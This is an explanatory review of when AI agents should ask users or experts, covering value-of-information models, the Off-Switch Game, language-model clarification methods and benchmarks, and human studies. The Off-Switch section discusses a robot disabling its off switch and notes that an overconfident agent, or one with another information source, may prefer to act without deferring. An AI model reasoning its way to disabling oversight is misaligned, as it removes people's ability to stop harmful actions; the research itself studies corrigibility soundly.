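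The 2011 study by Cohn and colleagues compared the two approaches using questions of the form "What would you do in this situation?" Such an answer is indirect evidence about the user's objectives, and it may be mistaken. The agent assumes that a user with reward function r would choose action a in situation s with probability

P(a | r, s) = e^(αQ(s, a, r)) / (sum of e^(αQ(s, b, r)) over all actions b)

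Q is the expected value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The user is more likely to name actions with higher Q, and makes fewer mistakes when α is larger. In the rover example with α = 10, a user asked whether to cross or detour would name the action that suits them about 82% of the time. Their answer would be worth about 0.049, compared with 0.076 for a reliable answer.

The competing method, Active Sampling, asks about the situation in which the agent is least sure what the user would do. One test used a grid of 441 squares with two sources of reward or penalty in unknown positions. Expected Myopic Gain chose the better first question throughout, as the theory predicts. When rewards in the near future counted far more than later ones, it stayed well ahead over all five questions, while Active Sampling did no better than asking at random. But at one intermediate setting,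 Active Sampling was ahead after four and five questions, which is possible because picking the best question each time does not guarantee the best series of questions.

Calculating the gain is also slow. In a simulated driving task, Active Sampling assessed each question about 200 times faster, so when time was very short it could consider more questions and find better ones. Expected Myopic Gain found better questions once the agent had about three seconds to choose. A combined method ranked 16 random questions with Active Sampling, then calculated the gain for the most promising. It did at least as well as either method at every time limit. Uncertainty is therefore useful for narrowing down a long list of questions, provided the agent makes the final choice by expected gain. A computer program played the user in all these tests, so they measure how well the agent chooses questions, not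 how well people answer them.

### The Off-Switch Game

An agent can also ask about a single action by proposing it and letting the user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this choice for a robot with an off switch. The robot is considering an action that has utility U for the user. The user knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling the switch so that the user can't intervene. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the user to allow it or switch the robot off.

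| Agent's choice | User allows the action | User switches the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational user allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore gives the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over the agent's belief gives

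E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

So deferring is at least as good as either acting at once or switching off, and strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is a special case, with the user's decision as the answer, of the theorem that getting an answer before choosing can't lower expected utility if asking doesn't itself reduce utility.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. If the agent defers, the user allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is better by 4, the expected harm the user prevents. The game leaves out the utility lost by consulting, but an agent that includes it should defer whenever that loss is below 4.

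### When the user makes mistakes

If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the expected utility of deferring is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting alone, and at higher values of e the agent does better without the user. This matches the simple rule for consulting an expert, because the agent is right 60% of the time if it acts alone, and so is a user who errs 40% of the time.

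The tolerable error rate depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome were −50 instead of −10, an agent that couldn't ask would switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Deferring to a user with error rate e would have an expected utility of 6 − 26e, which is above 0 only if e is below about 23%. Higher stakes make the user's supervision less valuable here because each mistaken approval does more harm, and the agent can safely switch itself off instead.

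People may be more careful when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a model in which the user allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a more erratic user. With β = 10, the user errs about 27% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and deferring has an expected utility of 3.3, compared with 2 for acting. If the action were worth only +1 or −1, the user would err 47.5% of the time, and deferring would have an expected utility of 0.125, compared with 0.2 for acting. The agent should consult this user about the important decision and make the minor one itself.

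If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the agent's best alternative is

σ² × (average sensitivity of the user's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that the user overrules the agent)

Sensitivity here is how fast the probability of permission rises as U rises. The first term is what the agent gains because the user's decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if the user overruled it at random. An uncertain agent should defer to a sensible user. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's decision would be little evidence of whether the car was doing it.

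*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error. The agent has to compare its confidence in its own decision with its confidence in the user's. Even if it reasons better and faster than the user, it may have good reason to defer, because the user knows more about what they want.

### An agent too sure of the user's wishes

An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to a rational user. If it thinks the user might make a mistake, it expects deferring to be worse than acting on its own judgement. This would be correct if the agent's certainty were justified.

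Suppose the agent in the example believes the action is good with probability 0.99, but the evidence supports only 0.6. It will defer only to a user who errs less than 1% of the time. If the user errs 5% of the time, the agent acts at once and gets an expected utility of 2, whereas deferring would have given 5.5. The opposite error is less serious here. If the evidence supports 0.99 but the agent believes 0.6, it will defer to a user who errs 10% of the time and get an expected utility of 8.9, whereas acting at once would have given 9.8.

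A designer who tries to make an agent safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants therefore also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Uncertainty also doesn't help if the agent considers the wrong possibilities. An agent may be unsure how its user weighs time against money but never consider that the user might value privacy. It may then be confident that an action is good and share the user's address without asking. Milli and colleagues found the same weakness in robots whose models left out something the human cared about.

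The game also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the user's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The incentive to defer can also disappear as the agent becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. A fixed rule against disabling the switch would still apply in both cases, which is also why Tang and colleagues keep permission out of the utility function.

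## Language-model agents that calculate the value of asking

When a user types "email the report to Sam", an agent built on a language model has to estimate from ordinary text what the user might mean, how likely each meaning is, and how the user would answer a question. Two methods published in 2026 have the language model make these estimates, then use them to calculate the value of consulting. In both, the user is also the expert the agent consults.

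### From a request to a decision

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out a procedure that the agent repeats until it acts:

1. The agent starts with a list of intentions the user might have.
2. The language model gives each intention a probability.
3. The model writes a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intention would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intentions gives the probability of each answer.
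5. The agent adds each imagined answer to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities of the intentions again, and finds the action that would then be best.
6. The agent uses these actions to calculate the value of consulting, then subtracts the consultation cost.
7. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it commits to the best action.

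In an invented example, the user knows three people called Sam. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the colleague, 0.3 to the client and 0.2 to the cousin. Emailing the right Sam is worth 10 and emailing another is worth 0, so emailing the colleague now has an expected utility of 5. The agent could first ask whether Sam is a colleague. If the user says yes, the utility is 10. If the user says no, the client's probability rises to 0.6, for an expected utility of 6. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the expected utility after asking is 8, and the answer is worth 3. If asking lowers utility by 1, the agent should ask. If emailing the right Sam were worth only 1, the answer would be worth 0.3, which is less than the utility lost by asking, so the agent should email the colleague without asking.

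In step 5, the language model makes a fresh probability estimate instead of applying Bayes' rule, as the usual calculation does. This lets it handle answers in ordinary language, but its estimate may not match the one Bayes' rule requires. After a "no", the client's probability should be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the model estimated 0.8, the agent would value the answer at 4 instead of 3.

### Four tasks with different stakes

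Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks. Two were versions of Twenty Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions before guessing. In one, it had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it had to diagnose a patient from a list of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10.

The third task was to recommend flights. The agent saw which flight a user had chosen in each of five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would choose. The flights differed on eight features, including price, airline and number of stops, and each user had a hidden utility function over these features. For each feature, the agent estimated the probability that the user preferred a lower value, preferred a higher value or didn't care. It could then ask multiple-choice questions,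 each about one feature. In the fourth task, the agent was given requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt", and shopped online to fulfill them. GPT-4o scored each purchase from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared the method with four alternatives. One agent never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, and one was instructed to ask when it was not confident enough to act. The fourth asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The table shows the utility GPT-4.1 achieved after a deduction for its questions, with any adjustable alternative at its best setting. The game scores are totals from ten animal games and one diagnosis.

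| Task and cost per question | Never ask | Instructed to ask | Fixed number | Confidence threshold | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, 0.01 | 0.70 | 10.26 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Games, 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.89 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
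| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The researchers report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, though they seem to count narrow losses, such as 14.14 against 14.40, as matches. The largest gain they report is 1.36, for Gemini-2.5-Flash in the games at a cost of 0.05. Their main results show a gain of only 0.26 for the same model, games and cost, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. More usefully, the method did about as well as the best alternative without anyone tuning a threshold for each task.

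Two games show why a single confidence threshold does badly. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the agent was only 55% confident in its guess of an alpaca after eight questions, but it stopped because another question was worth just 0.05. An agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions and made the same guess. In the diagnosis game, the agent was 90% confident after nine questions that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. Another question was still worth 0.70, so the agent continued, and after 13 questions it correctly diagnosed constipation.

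### When the user can correct a mistake

Dong and colleagues' agent has one chance to act. In many conversations, though, a user who gets the wrong result can simply say so. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in a method called REVOIR. It compares asking first with acting first, and counts a correction as another way to get information:

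value of acting first = expected utility of the first action + probability of a correction × (expected utility of the next action − cost of the correction)

If the first action is final, only the first term remains.

In the example of the three Sams, suppose the agent can ask one multiple-choice question that lists all three. The answer guarantees the right recipient, so asking has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9. If the agent acts first, it chooses the colleague and is right half the time. Suppose correcting a wrong choice lowers the user's utility by 1.5.

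| What happens if the agent acts first | Ask first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees a draft and corrects any mistake | 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 9.25 |
| The user sees a draft but notices only half the mistakes | 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 8.5 ≈ 7.1 |
| The email goes out and the user can't correct it | 9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| The email goes out, the user corrects it, but the wrong Sam has read it, which loses 20 | 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (8.5 − 20) = −0.75 |

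A correction costs more than a question here, but the agent pays for a question every time and for a correction only when it is wrong. If p is the probability that the first action is right, and the user notices every mistake, acting first is better when

(1 − p) × (cost of correction + harm that remains) < cost of asking

With p = 0.5, the agent should act first only if the total loss from a mistake is less than 2. An irreversible action usually leaves harm that can't be corrected, so the agent should draft the email without asking but ask before sending it.

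REVOIR also handles intentions not listed in advance. In its question-answering tests, the language model proposed five possible meanings in plain language and scored each from 0 to 10 for fit with the conversation. The agent turned these scores into probabilities. The model then wrote five questions, predicted how a user who intended each meaning would answer, and scored its own planned reply against each meaning. REVOIR set the probability that the user would correct the agent at one minus the probability of the most likely meaning.

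### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1 against the correct answer for the intended meaning. In one version the agent's first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it up to five times.

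The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using each method's highest-scoring setting. ReAct is a common type of agent that writes brief reasoning before each action and decides for itself when to ask. The two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty use the same beliefs as REVOIR. One keeps asking as long as the information gained outweighs the penalty for asking, and the other asks until uncertainty falls below a threshold.

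| Method | Questions, final answer | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |

The methods that ask have similar scores, so REVOIR's main advantage is how it uses the user's attention. The researchers tested it with seven limits on how many words the agent and user could exchange without penalty. Letting the user correct the agent roughly halved the number of questions REVOIR asked at every limit. The total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven limits. The other methods asked more questions when the user could correct them, although by the calculation they should have asked fewer.

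The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned as a ReAct agent. Above low effort, it rarely asked for clarification, and its answers did not improve consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question. These ReAct agents had no explicit cost to weigh, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to one.

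### Household preferences

In the second test, the agent prepared breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of these preferences that the breakfast satisfied. All the agents used Llama-3.1-70B. The fine-tuned agent had extra training in when to ask, using the 12 "familiar" users in each test. The other four users were new to it.

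| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences and asked about one-fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned agent, which satisfied about 44%. It did so even though it had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the others could ask as they cooked.

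The examples were the preference profiles of the familiar users, so the instructions already contained the right profile for each of those users, and the agent only had to recognize it. The 56.0% for new users is the fairer figure. Without any examples, REVOIR roughly equalled the agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR stopped asking mainly because the expected gain from another question was small.

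### Reducing uncertainty or improving the decision

Like Active Sampling, many language-model agents choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this is a special case of their calculation. Let b(θ) be the agent's probability for intention θ, and suppose the utility of acting were log b(θ), so that the agent gained only by being sure of the truth. The expected utility of acting would then be

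sum over intentions of b(θ) log b(θ) = −H(b)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If asking is free and acting brings no information, the value of asking equals the expected fall in entropy. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore acts as if its user cared about the agent's certainty and nothing else.

For example, a travel agent program has found three flights, all nonstop. It assigns a 50% probability to the user minding stops and a 90% probability to the user wanting the cheapest flight. Asking about stops would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking about price would remove 0.47 bits. But the answer about stops can't change the choice, so asking about them is worth nothing. If the right flight is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0, asking about price could raise the expected utility from 9 to 10.

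In the Llama-3.1-8B tests where the user could not correct the answer, the version based on information gain asked up to nine questions but never scored above 0.540. REVOIR scored higher at all seven word limits. When the user could correct the answer, the information-gain version had a higher best score than REVOIR, 0.577 against 0.569, but needed almost twice as many questions and corrections.

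Test designers also have to choose whether to score the information an agent gains or the decision it makes. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) withholds part of a planning problem, including some details that would not improve the plan, and scores the plan the agent produces. It contrasts this with an earlier test based on the game Battleship, which scores questions by how much they reveal about the hidden board.

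### Probabilities and rewards from the model itself

Both methods depend on numbers that the language model produces. Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's most likely answer was right at each level of confidence. Calibration was reasonable for animals but worse for diseases. This check barely tests the probabilities of the less likely answers, which also affect the value of a question.

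The method's results at higher costs suggest that the model can overestimate what a question is worth. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and a cost of 0.10 per question, the method scored 1.38 in the games, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not expect to lose by having the option to ask. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 made the opposite error and underestimated the value of asking. An agent that calculated with a cost of 0.01 asked more often and would have scored 0.28 at a true cost of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the agent that calculated with the true cost.

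*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) compared several ways of getting probabilities from language models, using log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes and is lower for better forecasts. On known facts, percentages that the models stated scored 0.51, hardly better than the 0.57 from using the overall average every time. The stated percentages were 0 or 100 in at least 89% of cases. Probabilities calculated from the models' internal scores for each possible answer did better, at 0.30. Dong and colleagues' method uses stated probabilities, and REVOIR uses stated scores.

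Repeated estimates may also be inconsistent with each other. Under Bayes' rule, an agent's possible later beliefs average to its present one, as they did for the rover. In the first Sam example, an estimate of 0.8 for the client after a no would make the average 0.4 instead of the original 0.3. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to test whether a model's changes of belief are predictable, which they should not be. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier controlled tests in which language models violated the property.

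The form of the agent's belief can matter as much as the model. In the kitchen task, one version of REVOIR kept probabilities for six complete preference profiles, and another kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, while the version with separate probabilities satisfied 49 to 52%. The answer to a question about milk bears directly on one preference, but it is hard to judge what it implies about a whole profile. With examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied about 50%.

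### Simulated users

Language models also played the users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests. To check the simulated user that handled ambiguous questions, the researchers had people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations. They agreed on 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. Of the ten rejected answers that people accepted, six conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that a simulated user would correct, which makes acting first less attractive.

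Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who gave more information at the start and pushed back less. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Testing with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

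Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a less helpful user, who brushed off a fifth of requests for clarification with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR's calculations did not account for these replies, but it still scored highest when its answer was final. ReAct agents did worse as such replies became more common. This is good evidence that REVOIR can cope with a user who doesn't answer, but the test did not cover users who answer wrongly.

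An agent that uses a language model to simulate its user's answers assumes that the user would answer as the model does. Sengupta measured the effect of a similar mismatch in a guessing game with 111 items. An agent that had learned from one family of models identified 48 to 50% of the items when the same family answered its questions, but only 18 to 19% when another family did. Allowing for both families recovered most of the lost accuracy.

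### Looking one question ahead

Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only together, like those about the user name and password. Suppose an agent must book a trip if its user and a client are in different cities, and each is equally likely to be in London or Paris. Learning only one person's location leaves the chance that a trip is needed at 50%. Both methods would therefore value each answer at zero, although the two answers together would show whether to book the trip.

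Sengupta compared methods that look different numbers of questions ahead, which neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did. In tasks designed so that answers mattered only in combination, looking one question further raised utility by 0.44, where a correct prediction was worth 1. On nine real datasets, looking three questions ahead instead of two gained only 0.01 on average, too little to distinguish from zero. In a larger version of the guessing game, looking further ahead identified about 4% more of the items. Looking further ahead therefore seems worthwhile mainly when there is reason to think the answers interact.

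Information gain also has an advantage here. Learning the user's location alone gives the agent no information about whether a trip is needed, but it removes half the uncertainty about the two locations. An agent that seeks information about the locations will therefore ask both questions. Sengupta found that a method of this kind, which also calculated when to stop, came close to a full three-question search with about a twelfth of the computation. But the method depends on a good description of what is unknown. In a problem with the same structure as the trip, adding one irrelevant fact to the description reduced the method's gain to zero, while an exact search that looked two questions ahead was unaffected.

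### Costs and utilities chosen by the experimenters

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold, but someone still has to set the stakes and the penalty for each question. They made a correct diagnosis worth 10 and subtracted 0.05 per question, so one correct diagnosis offset 200 questions. They also used the same penalty for the first question and the fifteenth, although people find repeated questions increasingly annoying. They present this as a first approximation that designers can replace.

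In the animal game, raising the cost of asking from 0.01 to 0.05 hardly changed how many questions GPT-4.1 asked. Its average went from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 8.5 to 4.2. A designer can't assume that a fivefold increase in cost will make an agent ask much less often.

In REVOIR's main tests on ambiguous questions, a message carried a penalty only if it exceeded 100 words from the agent or 50 from the user, so short questions carried none, however many the agent asked. With a fixed penalty for each question or correction instead, REVOIR performed best when that penalty was above 0.008 with a final answer, or above 0.002 with corrections. Below those thresholds, methods that asked more could do better.

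The scoring also left out the burden of reading a long answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with more than minimal reasoning, beat every method that asked questions by covering several meanings at once. For example, it listed the actors who played Santa in four versions of the film. The judge did not penalize length, so this counted as a better answer than one that addressed only the intended film. For a quick factual question, a short list may be better than a clarifying question, but an agent that has to send an email or cook breakfast can't cover every meaning this way.

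## How language models and people decide whether to ask

Many agents do none of the calculations described so far. The language model reads the task and either consults the expert or goes ahead, so the decision depends on the model's tendencies. You et al. tested how closely these tendencies follow the rule of maximum expected utility when the prompt states the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking.

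### A test with stated costs

The researchers gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could pick one of four answers or consult an expert. A correct answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned 0. The prompt included the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed penalty for consulting (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and one of six penalties for waiting, from 0 to 1.5 points, for a total of 54 combinations.

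The baseline is the simple rule for consulting an expert. If an error loses 1 point, the model should ask when its chance of being right is below the expert's accuracy minus the fee and the loss from waiting.

The researchers estimated the model's chance of being right with a separate prompt that didn't mention an expert, then calibrated the estimate on other questions. For example, if the expert is right 80% of the time, the fee is 0.1 and the penalty for waiting is 0.1, the model should ask when its own chance of being right is below 60%.

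At the highest waiting cost, 1.5, answering alone always scores higher than asking, so a model doesn't need to estimate anything to choose correctly. A correct answer from the expert scores at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scores 0. Even so, the models asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model. At a waiting cost of 0.8, asking an expert who is right 95% of the time scores at most 0.15 points on average, less than the 0.25 from guessing at random. The models still asked in 20.3% to 96.2% of trials.

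The models asked more often when they were less confident. With no waiting cost, they asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions on which they were least confident, and on 0% to 52.0% of those on which they were most confident. But how often they asked hardly changed with the terms they were offered, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Change in the terms | Change in asking under the baseline | Observed change |
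|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | −10.1 to −15.6 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with no costs | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |

In several models, a small cost made asking more common. A much better expert made almost no difference.

### Where the calculation breaks down

A test without knowledge questions showed that models could compare two expected scores but often failed to calculate them. The prompt stated the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, and the model had to choose the action with the higher expected score. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they chose the better action 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

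Arithmetic only partly explains when models ask. In the question-answering task, introducing a small deduction for consulting made all seven models ask more often, even when the prompt gave the expected score from consulting. In another test with no deductions, adding to the prompt that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking in five models, by up to 23 percentage points. Some models may consult more whenever the prompt includes more information about the expert.

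Designers can't fix this simply by putting the scores in the prompt. When the researchers did so for three of the models on science questions, the accuracy of the models' own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

The seven models were fairly small and ran with reasoning mode turned off. A wider survey, with an 80% expert and no fixed fee, covered 46 models from nine developers, including commercial models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time. The failure is therefore common but not universal. The survey does not reliably show which model is best, because the response format and the number of questions varied between models.

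Reasoning seems to help when the model has a penalty to reason about. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical prediction. The penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for passing the case on, so the right choice was to act only when accuracy was above 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

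| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cost not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

This may be why Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that extra reasoning didn't lead agents to ask for clarification, since their agents were given no stated cost. Without a stated cost, each model in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study had its own implicit threshold for escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when accuracy was about 53%, while the closely related GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Model size didn't predict the threshold, so a designer who replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often the agent asks.

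### Training the model or using an outside rule

You et al. also trained three of their models to make better choices. Training cut regret, the expected points a model loses by choosing the worse option, by 59% to 87%. Regret fell from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041.

Training also made the models less consistent. The researchers took groups of three conditions in which consulting had the same expected score, so a model should make the same choice in all three. Before training, the choices differed in 5% to 10% of these groups, and afterwards in 11% to 31%. Some of the earlier consistency was probably worthless, because a model that ignores the terms and always asks makes the same choice every time.

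Two control versions of one model, Qwen3-4B, support this reading. The researchers trained one with a fixed waiting cost and the other with stated terms that didn't match the correct choices, so it couldn't learn how the two were related. Both controls were almost perfectly consistent and still cut regret by 51% and 56%, compared with 80% for the corresponding full method. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require learning how to use the terms. When waiting costs were higher than those in its training, SmolLM3-3B, one of the fully trained models, also did worse than it had before training.

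DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success by training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But the training didn't teach it to estimate its chance of being right, which the prompt still supplied. When the prompt left that figure out, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

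The alternative is to take the choice away from the model. In a study by You et al., eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the expert. A separate program then applied the baseline rule to choose between the model's stored answer and the expert's. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than letting the models choose. The answers were the same either way, so the whole gain came from choosing better between them.

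The researchers then replaced the model's confidence on each question with its average accuracy on earlier questions. The gain was just as large, at 0.185 to 0.276 points. In this test, then, the rule helped by properly accounting for costs and average accuracy, and the model's confidence on individual questions added nothing. A designer could get the same benefit by measuring one accuracy figure for each model.

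This result may not carry over to other tasks. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the costs determined the choice regardless of the model's confidence. For example, the expert was right 64% of the time, so asking was a loss on every question when the waiting cost was 0.8. One of the models also reported the same confidence every time. If asking instead had no cost, and a model were right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% on the rest, its average accuracy would be 60%. A rule based on that average would always ask and score 0.64. A rule that distinguished the two halves would ask only about the harder one and score 0.77.

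### Asking before taking an action

An agent that asks too often in a quiz may ask too rarely when it has work to do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently.

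When the user hadn't requested the action, each model's rate of acting fell by between 78 and 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65. One model's rate varied by 52.5 points across equivalent wordings of the question, while another's varied by only 4.2.

All ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out the task with software tools than when they judged a proposed action. In one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A designer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do may therefore expect many more questions than users will get. The three models that Pochampally tested with written rules followed them almost perfectly, which is another reason to state permissions as rules instead of leaving them to the model's judgement.

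### How people choose between acting and asking

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on when people ask for clarification. In the first, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, half of them alcoholic. The customer was either almost certain to want one kind or equally likely to want either. Participants could list every drink, list one kind, or ask what the customer was looking for.

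With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but uncertain participants were more likely to list all the drinks. This makes sense because a short list gives the customer what they need without the participant having to ask.

The researchers explain the pattern with expected regret, another name for the value of consulting a perfect expert, in this case about what the customer wants. The right partial list has a utility of 1, the wrong one 0, and the full list 1 minus the burden of a long answer. The probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret R:

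P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c)))

Here c is the regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or answer, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. At the average fitted values (τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18), the model gives the following results.

| Drinks | Customer's preference | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Unclear | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
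| Eight | Fairly clear | List the likely kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four | Unclear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four | Fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

The last two rows are equal because a full list is the best answer whether or not the preference is clear. The model fitted the data better than versions that left out either uncertainty or the burden of a long answer. It didn't explain why people who had no information about the customer tended to choose whichever kind of drink the description mentioned last.

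In the second experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take various actions after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" There were one, two or three possible cabinets. A second cabinet raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third made no further difference. The rating for acting directly fell by about 26 points with the second cabinet and another 8 with the third. Part of this fall may be because people willing to guess had to divide their ratings among more cabinets.

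The severity of a possible mistake had a smaller effect. When the mistake would be breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet, the rating for asking was 4.5 points higher and the rating for acting was 6.6 points lower.

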